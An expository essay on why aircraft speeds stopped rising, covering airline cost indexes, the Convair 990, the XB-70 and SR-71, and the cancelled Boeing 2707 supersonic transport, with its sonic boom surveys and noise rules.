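Fuel is only part of the cost of a flight. Airlines also pay for crews and much of their maintenance by the hour, and an aircraft that arrives sooner may be able to make more flights. The cost index is the cost of an hour's flying, excluding fuel, divided by the cost of a pound of fuel. Pilots enter it into the aircraft's flight computer, which works out the cheapest speed. An index of zero treats time as free, so the aircraft flies at the speed that takes it furthest on its fuel. It flies close to its maximum permitted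 speed at the highest setting, where only time matters.

Before the oil crisis of 1973, fuel was cheap and the index was high. Ardema (1974), in *Sensitivity of Transport Aircraft Performance and Economics to Advanced Technology*, took 16.25 cents a gallon as typical of the higher prices before the crisis and 65 cents as an extreme price that might follow it. For illustration, if an hour of flight costs $700 excluding fuel, that $700 would buy 28,900 lb of fuel at 16.25 cents a gallon but only 7,200 lb at 65 cents.

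For the airliner in the table, that fourfold rise in the price of fuel lowers the cheapest speed from about Mach 0.865 to about Mach 0.84, a drop of only 17 mph. Flying slower than Mach 0.83 takes longer and saves no fuel, while above Mach 0.88 the extra fuel costs more than the time saved is worth.

Ardema found a bigger shift, because the study compared aircraft designed for each speed rather than one aircraft flown at different speeds. At the lowest fuel price, a swept-wing airliner at Mach 0.90 gave the best return on investment. Once fuel cost more than about 25 cents a gallon, a straight-winged design at Mach 0.80 gave a better return and used about 18% less fuel per seat-mile.

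Even with cheap fuel, the best return, 23.9% at Mach 0.90, was only slightly higher than the 23.5% for the straight-winged design at Mach 0.80. An airliner at Mach 0.98 returned 21.8%. Ardema's study also favoured speed by assuming that careful shaping could avoid wave drag altogether up to Mach 0.98, and that every aircraft flew the same number of hours a year, so faster ones made more flights. These figures give little support to the idea that the oil crisis stopped airliner speed from rising. Speeds had levelled off more than ten years earlier, and continued cheap fuel might have added a few hundredths of a Mach number.

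Airlines can also slow down the aircraft they already own. Filippone (2016), in *On the benefits of lower Mach number aircraft cruise*, calculated that this would save up to 1.8% of the fuel on a 1,000-nautical-mile flight. Most such estimates come from engineering models, but Brueckner and Abreu, in *Aircraft Speed and Fuel Usage*, used records of real flights and found the same U-shaped curve, in which fuel use is lowest at one speed and rises above and below it.

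Fuel prices fell in the mid-1980s and climbed to a new peak in July 2008, but new airliners still cruised at about Mach 0.8 to 0.85. In its 1999 report *Aviation and the Global Atmosphere*, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change did not expect the fleet's average speed to rise much beyond 500 knots (575 mph) in the next 50 years.

### Better wings and bigger fans

Two later inventions had small, opposite effects on airliner cruise speed. The first was the supercritical wing, which NASA tested on a modified aircraft in the early 1970s. Its upper surface is flatter than usual and its rear edge curves downwards more strongly. Air speeds up less over the flatter top, so shock waves form later and are weaker. Embry-Riddle credits these wings with extending airliner cruise to about Mach 0.85.

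A designer can also use that gain to make the wing thicker, longer or less swept at the old speed, which saves weight or drag. Ardema's straight-winged airliner, for example, cruised at Mach 0.80. Straight wings can be longer and narrower for the same weight, and a long, narrow wing produces less drag for its lift. After 1973, using the invention to save weight or drag was usually more valuable than using it to fly faster.

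The second was the high-bypass turbofan, which arrived with the Boeing 747 in 1970. In a turbofan, a large fan at the front pushes some air around the engine's core. The bypass ratio is the amount of air that goes around the core divided by the amount that goes through it. It was 1.4 in the engines of most 707s and about 5 in the first engines of the 747. According to NASA, the newer engines used about 20% less fuel for the same thrust.

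Turbofans save fuel because they push more air backwards at a lower speed. A jet's efficiency is 2V ÷ (V + J), where V is the aircraft's speed and J is the exhaust's speed. An aircraft flying at 530 mph puts 61% of the jet's energy to use if the exhaust leaves at 1,200 mph, and 80% if it leaves at 800 mph. These exhaust speeds are illustrative.

A slower exhaust also makes the engine less suitable for high speed. For a given flow of air, thrust is proportional to the difference between exhaust speed and aircraft speed. If the aircraft accelerates from 530 to 580 mph, the engine with the 1,200 mph exhaust loses 7% of its thrust, and the engine with the 800 mph exhaust loses 19%. National Space Society's *The Space Shuttle Decision* compares the fan to a high-speed propeller, which has the same weakness. In Ardema's study, the best bypass ratio for a swept-wing airliner fell from 4.2 at Mach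 0.80 to 3.2 at Mach 0.90. Each time a bigger fan improved fuel economy, it therefore also made it a little harder to fly faster.

Imitation across the industry came too late to have caused the plateau in airliner speed. Economists speak of a dominant design when an industry settles on one form of product and then mostly enlarges or refines it, and aviation historians often give the 707 as an example. Frenken and Leydesdorff (2010), in *Scaling Trajectories in Civil Aircraft (1913-1997)*, tested this by comparing the proportions of 143 aircraft, including their power, wingspan, weight, speed and range. They found that Boeing did scale its later airliners from the 707, but the wider industry began to converge only after the Boeing 767, which entered service in 1982. Airliner speed had by then been level for over twenty years.

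### The Convair 990

Convair, the largest division of the American arms maker General Dynamics, tried to sell a faster subsonic airliner. According to Time's *Corporations*, it had designed its first jet airliner, the 880, around the wishes of Howard Hughes, who ordered 30 for the airline TWA and then took a year to find the money. Meanwhile, United Air Lines chose a Boeing. Convair needed another large customer, and American Airlines wanted an all-first-class service across the United States that would be at least 45 minutes faster than its rivals' 707s and DC-8s.

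The fullest account of what followed is *Blue Streak* by Yesterday's Airlines, on an enthusiasts' website. In November 1958 American ordered 25 of the new aircraft, later named the Convair 990, for about $100 million. Convair accepted 25 old DC-7s, at more than double their market value, instead of a cash deposit. It also guaranteed a speed of 635 mph, 7% above the 707's fastest cruise and 15% above its economical cruise.

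Convair fitted the 990 with turbofans and added two large pods to the rear edge of each wing. The pods held fuel and smoothed the change in the aircraft's cross-section behind the wing, as Whitcomb's area rule required. Time reports that Convair skipped building a prototype to save time. Test flights began in January 1961, and the outer engines soon started to oscillate on their mountings. The aircraft could reach its top speed only by burning far too much fuel. Even at 584 mph, it was not certain to cross the country nonstop.

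The 990 could come near 635 mph only at about 21,500 feet, far below the usual cruising height of a jet. Sound travels faster in the warmer air there, at about 700 mph, so 635 mph is Mach 0.90. The same speed at 35,000 feet would have been Mach 0.96. But the air is much denser at 21,500 feet, and Yesterday's Airlines puts the fuel consumption at almost double that of economical flight.

In September 1961 American cut its order for Convair 990s to 20 and took $300,000 off the price of each of the first 15. Convair had until February to reach 620 mph, or American could return them all. The first 990s entered service in March 1962 and were no faster than American's 707s. Convair later improved the design, and NASA lists its maximum cruise as Mach 0.89, the highest of any subsonic jet airliner. By the time Convair made the improvements, American had little use for the plane. It began selling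 its 990s in 1965 and flew the last one in October 1968.

Convair built 37 of the 990 and 65 of the 880. In January 1962 Time put General Dynamics' loss on the two at $425 million, the largest on a single product in American business history. Later that year Time raised the figure to $470 million, more than twice Ford's loss on the Edsel, a failed car. General Dynamics World (1990), the company's newsletter, gives $433 million. HistoryNet gives $185 million but notes that some estimates are far higher. At $425 million, the loss was about $4.2 million per aircraft, more than American had agreed to pay for each one.

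American signed a contract for a much faster airliner, the 990, although on terms so generous that it risked little. The aircraft arrived late, fell short on range and was at first no faster than American's 707s. Pratt & Whitney had meanwhile found a way to convert the 707's engines to turbofans, which removed much of the 990's advantage. Part of the loss also came from the 880. For these reasons, the loss is only limited evidence that airlines refused to pay for speed.

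The 990 is better evidence of how much fuel extra speed required. Convair tried to get that speed with the best aerodynamics then available, but the drag rise made the aircraft burn too much fuel. The highest cruise speed it eventually reached did not win many orders, because the 707's fastest cruise was only Mach 0.02 slower and the 707 could carry more people further.

### Did fare regulation keep airliners fast?

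Until 1978 the Civil Aeronautics Board, a US government agency, set domestic air fares and decided which airlines could fly which routes. Some people argue that airlines competed on speed because they could not compete on price, and that deregulation ended this. The first claim is plausible, because if every ticket from New York to Los Angeles costs the same, a passenger may well choose the flight that arrives 45 minutes earlier. American planned to compete this way with the 990.

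The dates are a problem for the second half, because airliner cruise speed levelled off around 1960, eighteen years before deregulation. The 990 failed, and American sold it, while fares were still regulated. Airlines also cared about cost in those years, because with fixed fares every cent they saved on a seat-mile could become profit, at least until the Board next adjusted fares. There was some price competition too. AVweb's writer recalls flying from New York to Europe on Pan American in the early 1970s on a youth fare about a quarter below the full price.

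American fare regulation cannot explain why airliners built for other markets settled at similar speeds. The Soviet Tupolev Tu-104, which flew from 1956 for a state airline, had an economical cruise of Mach 0.75 and a maximum of Mach 0.85. Britain's Vickers VC-10, designed for routes to Africa, India and Australia, had about the same economical cruise as the 707.

Deregulation may still have affected how close to the limit airlines chose to fly. Once airlines could undercut one another, passengers could choose between a cheaper ticket and a faster flight. But the jumps in fuel prices in 1973 and 1979 also made slower flight more attractive, so the two effects are difficult to separate. The speeds in question differed by at most a few hundredths of a Mach number.

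## The XB-70 and the SR-71: why air forces stopped buying speed

Air forces do not have to recover the cost of speed from fares. In the 1950s they were willing to pay a great deal for speed because a bomber or spy plane that flew higher and faster was harder to shoot down. The top speed of American fighters rose from about Mach 1 to Mach 2 in three years, and in 1956 Convair flew the B-58, the first supersonic bomber. But the speed record last rose in 1976 and the altitude record in 1977. According to *The Closing of the Aviation Frontier* in Invention & Technology, later fighters have generally stayed below Mach 2.5.

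### The Mach 3 bomber

The US Air Force wanted a successor to the B-52, its main subsonic bomber, with the same range and bomb load but the speed of the B-58. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Ride of the Valkyrie* (2006) describes the original 1955 plan for an aircraft that would cruise at Mach 0.9 and go supersonic only for a final dash of 1,000 miles. The Air Force rejected proposals from Boeing and North American Aviation for aircraft weighing up to 750,000 lb. Each wingtip would have carried a detachable fuel tank and wing section the size of a medium bomber.

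An aircraft that flew the whole way at Mach 3 turned out to be smaller, partly because range depends on speed multiplied by lift-to-drag ratio. With equal fuel consumption per pound of thrust, an aircraft with a ratio of 6 at Mach 3 flies about as far as one with a ratio of 21 at Mach 0.85. Supersonic engines burn more fuel per pound of thrust, so the designers needed a ratio higher than 6. In 1956 Alfred Eggers and Clarence Syvertson of the NACA proposed putting the engines in a box under a triangular wing, where the box's shock wave would raise the air pressure beneath the wing. North American used the idea and gained about 30% more lift with no extra drag. Boeing distrusted the idea, and in December 1957 North American won the contract for the bomber, the B-70.

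By then an intercontinental ballistic missile could reach the Soviet Union in about half an hour, while the B-70, at 2,000 mph, would need two and a half hours to cover 5,000 miles. President Eisenhower said discussing the B-70 was like discussing bows and arrows in the age of gunpowder. On 1 December 1959, after the programme had cost $360 million, his administration cut it to a single test aircraft. In August 1960 it restored enough of the money for twelve aircraft.

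President Kennedy ended the B-70 as a weapon on 28 March 1961. In *Special Message to the Congress on the Defense Budget*, Kennedy (1961) argued that the bomber could not be ready in useful numbers until well after 1965, when the country would already have a large missile force, and that it was easier to destroy than missiles, on the ground and in the air. The government had already provided about $800 million for the program. Kennedy kept a few prototypes for research, which would bring the total to $1.3 billion by 1967, and said this would save $1.4 billion compared with the previous development plan. He also asked for no more B-58s.

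The Air Force tried again in March 1962 with a plan for 210 reconnaissance versions at $10 billion, or about $48 million each. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, refused. North American finished two XB-70s as research aircraft. According to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *North American XB-70 Valkyrie*, the first reached Mach 3 in October 1965, after which structural concerns limited it to Mach 2.5. The second held Mach 3 for 32 minutes in May 1966, but a fighter collided with it and destroyed it the following month. The programme cost $1.48 billion for 253 hours in the air, or nearly $6 million an hour.

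### Could missiles have shot it down?

Kennedy's argument about cost is easier to accept than his argument about vulnerability. In May 1960 a Soviet missile shot down a U-2, an American spy plane that flew at the same altitude as the B-70, according to Invention & Technology. But the B-70 would have flown about four times as fast. Two Lockheed spy planes, the A-12 and the SR-71, later flew at the B-70's speed and somewhat higher. In *Archangel*, the CIA's chief historian, Robarge (2012), counts nearly 3,600 missions by the two types and hundreds of attempts to shoot them down, all of which failed. The closest call came in October 1967, when North Vietnam fired at least six missiles at an A-12 and a piece of metal lodged in its wing.

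That record does not prove that a B-70 would have survived over the Soviet Union. The bomber weighed more than four times as much as an A-12, whose designers had worked hard to reduce its radar reflection, and it would have faced much heavier defences.

The Air Force found that bombers could evade radar better by flying low. Radar waves travel in nearly straight lines, so the curve of the Earth hides a low aircraft. Over flat ground, a radar can see an aircraft at a distance of roughly

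√(2h) miles,

where h is the aircraft's height in feet. At 75,000 feet, a bomber comes into view 387 miles away, and at 2,000 mph it needs almost 12 minutes to arrive. At 200 feet, it comes into view only 20 miles away, and at 600 mph it arrives in two minutes. The slower bomber gives the defenders much less warning.

Drag and heating in the dense air near the ground rule out Mach 3, so the B-70's speed was useless in low flight. The B-52 proved well suited to flying low, and the later F-111 and B-1B bombers also relied on it. The Air Force had retired the B-58 by 1970, but it still flies the B-52.

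### Heat and titanium

The CIA chose the A-12 in August 1959 to replace the U-2. The SR-71 was the Air Force's slightly longer, two-seat version. *Blackbird Facts* (Merlin, 2013) gives their design cruise speed as Mach 3.2, limited by the temperature of the structure.

Air that an aircraft brings to a stop turns its energy of motion into heat. Its temperature becomes

T × (1 + 0.2M²),

where T is the temperature of the surrounding air, measured from absolute zero, and M is the Mach number. The table assumes outside air at −69°F, which is typical of the lower stratosphere.

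| Mach number | Temperature of the stopped air (°F) |
|---|---|
| 0.85 | −10 |
| 2.0 | 240 |
| 3.0 | 630 |
| 3.2 | 730 |
| 4.0 | 1,180 |
| 5.0 | 1,880 |

Most of the skin stays cooler than this, partly because it radiates heat away. Lockheed painted the aircraft black because dark surfaces radiate heat better. *Design and Development of the Blackbird* (Merlin, 2009) gives average surface temperatures of 462 to 622°F, with some parts as hot as 1,050°F.

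Aluminium, the usual material for aircraft, could not withstand these temperatures, and steel was heavy. Lockheed therefore used titanium alloys for 93% of the structure's weight. They were nearly as strong as stainless steel and weighed about half as much, but they were hard to obtain and work. Lockheed rejected most of the early deliveries, and the CIA secretly bought some of the metal from the Soviet Union. At first a drill bit wore out after 17 holes. Panels welded in summer failed within weeks, while those welded in winter lasted. Engineers traced the fault to the local water, which contained more chlorine in summer.

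Nobody found a fuel tank sealant that could withstand both the fuel and repeated heating and cooling, so the A-12 leaked fuel on the ground. It took off with little fuel, filled up from a tanker aircraft and then climbed until heat expanded the metal and closed the gaps.

Robarge reports that Lockheed first quoted $96.6 million for 12 aircraft. By November 1963 the government had spent $400 million and expected to need another $300 million to complete 15 for the CIA and the Air Force. The $700 million total works out to about $47 million per aircraft, more than ten times what American Airlines had agreed to pay for a Convair 990.

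### The J58 and its air inlets

The A-12's engine, the Pratt & Whitney J58, was a turbojet with an afterburner, though people often call it a ramjet or a turbo-ramjet. A ramjet has no compressor or turbine and relies on its forward speed to compress the air, so it cannot start from rest. The J58's compressor and turbine kept working at Mach 3.2. At high speed, some of the air left the compressor partway through and flowed through pipes directly to the afterburner. This bypass kept the rear of the compressor from choking when the air was very hot.

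The confusion probably arises because the air inlet did much of the compression, as it does in a ramjet. The compressor needed air moving slower than sound, so the inlet had to slow it from Mach 3.2 to below Mach 1. In the ideal case, bringing air to rest from Mach M multiplies its pressure by

(1 + 0.2M²)^3.5,

which is about 49 at Mach 3.2. Real inlets achieve less because shock waves waste some of the energy.

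A movable cone in each inlet kept the shock wave in the right place. If the shock wave slipped out of the inlet, the airflow broke down and the engine lost most of its thrust. The aircraft then swung violently to one side, sometimes hard enough to throw the pilot's head against the cockpit. In *The Oxcart Story*, a CIA account of the programme, McIninch calls the inlet trouble one of its most formidable difficulties. The trouble was worst between Mach 2.4 and 2.8. The original mechanical controls reacted too slowly, and Lockheed eventually had to redesign the system with electronic ones.

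The rocket-powered X-2 reached Mach 3.2 in 1956, on a flight that killed its pilot, Milburn Apt. Most of the work on the A-12 went into sustaining that speed safely for an hour or more. The A-12 passed Mach 2 in November 1962, Mach 3 on 20 July 1963, and reached its design speed of Mach 3.2 in November 1963. But two years after its first flight, it had spent less than an hour in total at Mach 3. The CIA declared it ready for missions in November 1965.

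### The last speed records

The top speed of jet aircraft effectively stopped rising in 1965. On 1 May that year the YF-12A, an interceptor version of the A-12, set a speed record of 2,070 mph. A week later an A-12 reached 2,171 mph, according to Merlin, but the CIA did not seek a record. The SR-71, a sister aircraft, set a record of 2,193 mph in 1976, only 1% faster than the A-12 had flown eleven years earlier.

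The Air Force wanted 93 production interceptors based on the YF-12A. In one test, a YF-12A flying at Mach 3.2 shot down an uncrewed bomber 120 miles away. McNamara judged that the Soviet bomber threat did not justify the cost and that slower, cheaper interceptors would be enough. Congress repeatedly voted money for the aircraft, but he refused to spend it. The Air Force had already cancelled another Mach 3 interceptor, the F-108, in 1959 because of its projected cost. In 1968 it ordered Lockheed to destroy the tooling for the whole A-12 family, which made it much harder for a later government to restart production.

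### Satellites take over

The CIA bought the A-12 to fly over the Soviet Union, but it never did. After the loss of the U-2, presidents would not approve such flights, and by 1965 satellites were taking the necessary photographs. A satellite in low orbit travels at about 17,000 mph, with almost no air around it to cause heating.

But satellites could not respond quickly to a crisis, so fast aircraft were still useful for some missions. An A-12 photographed the US Navy ship *Pueblo* three days after North Korea seized it in January 1968. Officials had already decided in December 1966, five months before the A-12's first mission, to close the programme. The Air Force was about to have the SR-71 for such missions, and the budget office questioned paying for two similar fleets. The A-12 flew 29 missions and retired in June 1968. Robarge attributes the decision to budget pressure and rivalry between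 the CIA and the Air Force, and finds no fault with the aircraft.

Kelly Johnson, who led the design, wrote in 1967 that he and the CIA's Richard Bissell had agreed in 1959 that there would be only one more round of spy planes before satellites took over. The SR-71 lasted longer, serving until 1990 and again from 1995 to 1997, though the slow U-2 outlasted it. The SR-71 was expensive to fly, and satellites had become much better by then.

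### Higher and faster in research

Research aircraft had already flown much faster than the SR-71, but only briefly. An X-15 reached 4,519 mph (Mach 6.7) in October 1967 on rocket fuel that lasted a couple of minutes. Even so, the heat burned through part of its lower tail, and the aircraft never flew again.

The MiG-25 also reached its record altitude of 123,523 feet only briefly, in a zoom climb, in which the pilot builds up speed and then converts it into height. Ignoring drag and thrust, an aircraft that slows from 1,600 to 800 mph as it climbs gains about 64,000 feet. It cannot stay there, because the air is too thin to hold it up at that speed. An A-12 could cruise at about 90,000 feet, which was more useful for reconnaissance.

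Heat limited titanium aircraft like the SR-71 to speeds not far above Mach 3.2. Air forces could have paid for other materials and engines to go faster, as the X-15's builders had, but they had little reason to because missiles and satellites did the most important jobs at lower cost. The limit for military aircraft in general was therefore strategic and economic. NASA flew YF-12s until the late 1970s, when it shifted its research from speed to efficiency.

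Work on hypersonic flight (above Mach 5) has nevertheless continued. NASA's uncrewed X-43A reached 6,755 mph in November 2004 with a scramjet, a ramjet in which the air stays supersonic while the fuel burns. Russia and China have put hypersonic missiles into service, and the United States has been developing its own. Armed forces still value speed because it gives defenders less time to react, and a missile is a cheaper way to get it than a reusable aircraft. A missile has to survive the heat only once and carries no crew or fuel for a return flight. No air force is known to operate a reusable hypersonic aircraft with jet engines.

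## The Boeing 2707: the supersonic airliner that was expected and cancelled

Around 1960, when jets had just begun to replace propeller airliners, many engineers expected supersonic airliners to replace the jets. Goodmanson and Romberg of Boeing expected the first ones around 1970 and estimated that airlines would need about 450 of them by 1975. In December 1966 the US government chose Boeing to build one, the 2707. Congress stopped paying for it in March 1971, before Boeing completed a prototype.

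### Forecasts of airliner speed

Goodmanson and Romberg chose 1970 partly because airlines planned to write off their first jets over ten years and should then be able to afford new aircraft. They saw little point in flying faster than Mach 3, because each increase in speed saves less time than the last. Excluding climb and descent, a 3,500-mile flight takes 6 hours 15 minutes at 560 mph, 2 hours 39 minutes at Mach 2, 1 hour 46 minutes at Mach 3 and 1 hour 20 minutes at Mach 4. An airline also gains little from a shorter trip unless the time saved lets the aircraft make another trip.

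They were more cautious than the figure of 450 suggests. They thought no American manufacturer could afford to develop the aircraft without government help, and that fuel would make up about half of its direct operating cost. They considered supersonic flights across the United States "extremely doubtful" because of the noise on the ground, and left these routes out of their estimate. They also warned that air traffic forecasts had a poor record. Seven years after a public agency published one in 1950, traffic was twice what the agency had predicted.

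Ralph Lenz of the US Air Force proposed a more formal method in a 1962 report, *Technological Forecasting*. Combat aircraft had usually reached a given speed years before transport aircraft did, so he predicted transport speeds by applying a time lag to combat aircraft speeds. The 707, for example, entered service almost 11 years after the first flight of the B-47, the jet bomber it descended from. The Mach 2 B-58 bomber flew in 1956 and the XB-70 reached Mach 3 in 1965, so the same lag gives a Mach 2 airliner in 1967 and a Mach 3 airliner in 1976. This forecast holds only if airlines eventually want the speeds air forces have bought. Airlines wanted the 707's speed because it came with a lower seat-mile cost.

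Cockburn (1968), in *A New Phase in Aviation?*, wrote that the speeds of military and civil aircraft had doubled every decade for over 50 years. The speed record did double about every ten years between 1909 and 1965. Airliner cruise speed rose more slowly, doubling about every 13 years between 1926 and 1958.

Cockburn, who worked at Britain's Royal Aircraft Establishment, argued that the causes of the trend had changed and that "economic productivity" would now decide how fast aircraft flew. He expected subsonic aircraft to remain the mainstay of aviation for many years, but also expected demand for supersonic airliners to grow on long international routes.

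In the month that Congress stopped funding the 2707, the US National Materials Advisory Board's *Technological Forecasting and Its Application to Engineering Materials* (1971) used airliner speed to show how a forecaster can pick the wrong measure. The report said the trend in speed implied that the new wide-body airliners should all fly at Mach 2. But airlines cared mainly about cost per ton-mile. The new aircraft did fit the trend in ton-miles per hour, which a manufacturer can raise by building bigger aircraft as well as faster ones. The board also mentioned that forecasters had earlier erred in the opposite direction by treating the speed of sound as an upper limit.

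The board was right, but its task was easy because the Boeing 747 had already been in service for a year. Cockburn deserves more credit because he wrote before any supersonic airliner had flown. He was right about subsonic aircraft and about what would decide the matter, though wrong about the growing demand. Goodmanson and Romberg also looked closely at costs, but they concluded that supersonic airliners would earn a better return than subsonic jets. A forecaster therefore needed both the right measure and a good estimate of the costs of an aircraft that nobody had built.

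*Forecasting maximum speed of aeroplanes* (Murthy and Staib, 1984) compared the performance of eight forecasting models. Even a perfect forecast of maximum speed would have misled an airline planner in 1960, because airliner speed no longer followed top speed.

### Requirements and doubts

President Kennedy announced the American supersonic transport (SST) programme on 5 June 1963, the day after Pan American said it had reserved six Concordes. The Federal Aviation Agency (FAA), which regulated civil flying, ran the programme. The agency's head, Najeeb Halaby, had warned Kennedy that if Concorde succeeded, an American president might one day fly in a foreign aircraft.

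The fullest official account is the Office of Technology Assessment's *Advanced High-Speed Aircraft* (1980), a study for Congress. The first concept was a 400,000 lb titanium aircraft that would carry 125 to 160 passengers at least 4,000 nautical miles at Mach 2.7 or faster. It had to be as quiet as subsonic jets during take-off and landing.

At 200 lb each with luggage, 160 passengers weigh 32,000 lb, so the payload would have been 8% of take-off weight. If the structure had come out heavier than planned by just 2% of take-off weight, or 8,000 lb, the aircraft would have lost a quarter of its payload.

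Three manufacturers submitted designs in January 1964. Lockheed proposed a Mach 3 aircraft for 218 passengers, North American proposed a version of its B-70 bomber for 187, and Boeing proposed a Mach 2.7 aircraft for 150. The government and a panel of ten airlines found that none met the requirements for both range and payload, and that none seemed likely to make a profit.

The economic doubts were even older. Studies for the FAA by the RAND Corporation in 1962 and the Stanford Research Institute in 1963 found "no direct economic justification for an SST program", according to the Office of Technology Assessment. The FAA then commissioned further studies, and the market forecast rose from 25–125 aircraft to 500 and eventually to over 800.

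Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, led a committee that advised the president on the programme. He thought the government should build an SST only if it would make money, and he doubted that it would. He also knew that the A-12 spy plane, which was still secret, was having repeated unforeseen problems at high speed. McNamara never persuaded President Johnson to cancel the SST, but he delayed it by asking the companies for more design work, hoping that technology would catch up. At the end of 1966 the government chose Boeing to build the aircraft and General Electric to build its engines.

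The Office of Technology Assessment gives several reasons why the programme went ahead despite the doubts. Engineers argued that money and time would solve the technical problems, and every head of the FAA in the 1960s publicly supported an American SST. The aircraft had also become a symbol of national technology, like the Moon landing programme.

### The swing wing

A short, thin, steeply swept wing has low drag above Mach 1 but gives little lift at take-off and landing speeds. Boeing therefore designed a pivoting wing that the pilot could extend for take-off and fold back for supersonic flight.

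The swing wing's pivots and the structure around them were heavy. A heavier aircraft needs more thrust and a larger wing, which add more weight, and Boeing could not find a design in which the weight stopped growing. By 1968 the swing wing had added 25 tons (50,000 lb), more than the entire payload in the original requirements.

The range equation shows the effect. Take an illustrative 700,000 lb aircraft that burns 300,000 lb of fuel in cruise and flies 4,000 nautical miles. If 50,000 lb of structure replaces the same weight of fuel, and speed, lift-to-drag ratio and fuel consumption per pound of thrust stay the same, the range becomes

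4,000 × ln(700 ÷ 450) ÷ ln(700 ÷ 400) ≈ 3,160 nautical miles.

That is barely the distance from New York to Paris, with nothing in reserve for headwinds or a diversion.

In October 1968 Boeing replaced the swing wing with a fixed one. The government had provided $650 million by then. The programme, including preparations for production, would now cost about $4.5 billion, of which the government would pay $1.7 billion. The government would get its money back once Boeing had delivered 300 aircraft, but customers had reserved only 122 by the time the programme was cancelled.

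### Sonic booms over two cities

The shock waves from a supersonic aircraft reach the ground as a sonic boom, which people hear along its whole supersonic path, not only where the aircraft passes Mach 1. Engineers measure a boom by its overpressure, the sudden rise in air pressure. For the SST, the FAA allowed 2 lb per square foot during acceleration and 1.5 lb in cruise. The lower figure is less than a thousandth of normal air pressure, but the rise is abrupt enough to startle people and shake houses. Heavier aircraft make stronger booms because they need more lift. Goodmanson and Romberg had calculated that a supersonic airliner's boom would be objectionable even from 70,000 feet.

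The first large test of public reaction to sonic booms took place in St. Louis from July 1961 to April 1962. According to *Effects of Sonic Boom on People* (Nixon and Borsky, 1966), Air Force B-58 bombers produced about 150 booms over the area, with overpressures of up to about 3 lb per square foot. Interviewers questioned about 1,000 residents twice without revealing that the survey was about booms. About 90% said that booms had interfered with their daily lives, mostly by shaking the house, and 35% were annoyed, but fewer than 1% made a formal complaint. Nixon and Borsky concluded that no level of overpressure was low enough for everyone to accept. People were also more willing to put up with booms from military aircraft than from airliners, and only a quarter thought a commercial SST was very important.

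A larger test in Oklahoma City came closer to an airline schedule. Between February and July 1964, supersonic aircraft made 1,253 booms there, at eight a day for most of the period. *Community Reactions to Sonic Booms in the Oklahoma City Area* (Borsky, 1965) describes how interviewers spoke to almost 3,000 adults three times. They asked, among other things, whether residents could learn to live with eight booms a day indefinitely. The table gives the median overpressure within eight miles of the flight path.

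| Period in 1964 | Median boom (lb per square foot) | Seriously annoyed | Could not accept eight booms a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 February to 19 April | 1.13 | 37% | under 10% |
| 20 April to 14 June | 1.23 | 44% | 19% |
| 15 June to 25 July | 1.60 | 56% | 27% |

Opposition may have grown because the booms got stronger or because people got tired of them. To separate these explanations, Borsky compared districts at different distances from the flight path. Booms of the same strength reached the nearest district in the first period, the middle district in the second and the farthest in the third. In each case, 37 or 38% of people were annoyed, so the strength of the booms seems to have mattered more than the length of exposure.

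The 27% figure excludes the 29% of residents who thought it improper to complain even if the booms annoyed them. Borsky left them out because their answers might hide what they felt. If all of them could have accepted the booms, the share of all residents who could not would fall to 19%. But Oklahoma City was a favourable place for the test, because about a third of residents had personal or family ties to aviation and there were no booms at night. Even 19% would be a very large number of people if airliners crossed the whole country at supersonic speed.

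The number of complaints was a poor guide to public opinion. Fewer than 5% of residents contacted the FAA, and 70% did not know where to complain. Around 40% thought booms had damaged their homes, though engineers found no significant damage to the test houses. During the tests, Time's *Aviation Boom Town* still reported that SSTs were due to start crisscrossing the country in the early 1970s. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, the public reaction convinced Boeing that its SST could fly supersonically only over water, which removed about a third of the trips in the original market estimates.

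### The campaign, the noise standard and the votes

Until the mid-1960s most critics were officials, airlines and specialists. In 1967 the physicist William Shurcliff founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom, which had more than 2,000 members by the end of the year. His 1970 book on the subject sold over 150,000 copies. Environmental groups joined in, and a coalition against the SST eventually included 31 organisations. Many campaigners objected on principle to an expensive aircraft that taxpayers would finance and only the rich would use. Sixteen prominent economists, among them Milton Friedman, Kenneth Arrow, Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow, expressed reservations about the programme.

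The fiercest argument was about ozone, a gas in the stratosphere that absorbs much of the Sun's ultraviolet light. SSTs would release water vapour and nitrogen oxides there as they cruised. One molecule of nitric oxide can destroy many molecules of ozone, because it takes an oxygen atom from one, passes the atom on and becomes nitric oxide again. Critics warned that hundreds of SSTs might thin the ozone layer and cause more skin cancer. In 1971 the evidence was preliminary. It justified research, but it was weak support for the claim that an SST fleet would be dangerous. By 1980 the Office of Technology Assessment considered that the early predictions had substantially overstated the ozone loss, though it added that the science was still developing.

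Noise around airports was a more immediate problem for Boeing. In late 1969 the Department of Transportation told the company that the SST would have to meet a new standard 12 decibels below the previous one, which meant cutting the sound power to about one-sixteenth. Engineers usually make a jet quieter by slowing its exhaust, but the engine must then move more air for the same thrust, which makes it bigger and heavier. Boeing now expected the aircraft to weigh 100,000 lb more than a 747, carry two-thirds as many passengers and cost twice as much to buy. It told the department that it no longer planned to put the SST into production, and that the government would have to pay for any further changes.

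In March 1971 the House of Representatives voted 217 to 203 to remove all funding for the SST. The Senate then voted 51 to 46 against restoring it. The programme had cost about $1 billion over eight years. In 1973 the FAA banned civil supersonic flight over land, a rule that lasted half a century before the government moved to revise it.

### Opposition or economics?

The campaign may well have decided the votes. If eight members had switched sides, the House would have reversed its decision, and three senators could have done the same in the Senate. Without the campaign, Boeing would probably have finished its two prototypes.

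It is much less likely that airlines would have bought hundreds of SSTs. Two studies had found no economic case for the aircraft years before any public campaign. Boeing developed the 747 with its own money but resisted paying even a quarter of the SST's cost. By the time of the votes, it had told the government that it did not plan to produce the aircraft. The 122 reservations are evidence of some demand, but customers had put up only $81 million for them, or about $660,000 per aircraft.

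A supporter of the SST could argue with some justification that regulation had ruined the economics, because the noise standard made the aircraft heavier and the sonic boom kept it from flying fast over land. At Mach 2.7, with two-thirds of the 747's seats, an SST would have produced about 2.1 times as many seat-miles an hour as the 747. At twice the price, its purchase cost per seat-mile would have been about the same as the 747's if both flew the same number of hours. If it flew over land at the 747's speed, its purchase cost per seat-mile would have been three times the 747's.

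But even over the ocean, where the boom did not matter, the SST would have burned far more fuel per seat-mile than subsonic jets. The 1964 designs already looked unprofitable, five years before the 1969 noise standard. Without the 1973 federal ban, airlines would still have faced complaints and damage claims over the boom from millions of people.

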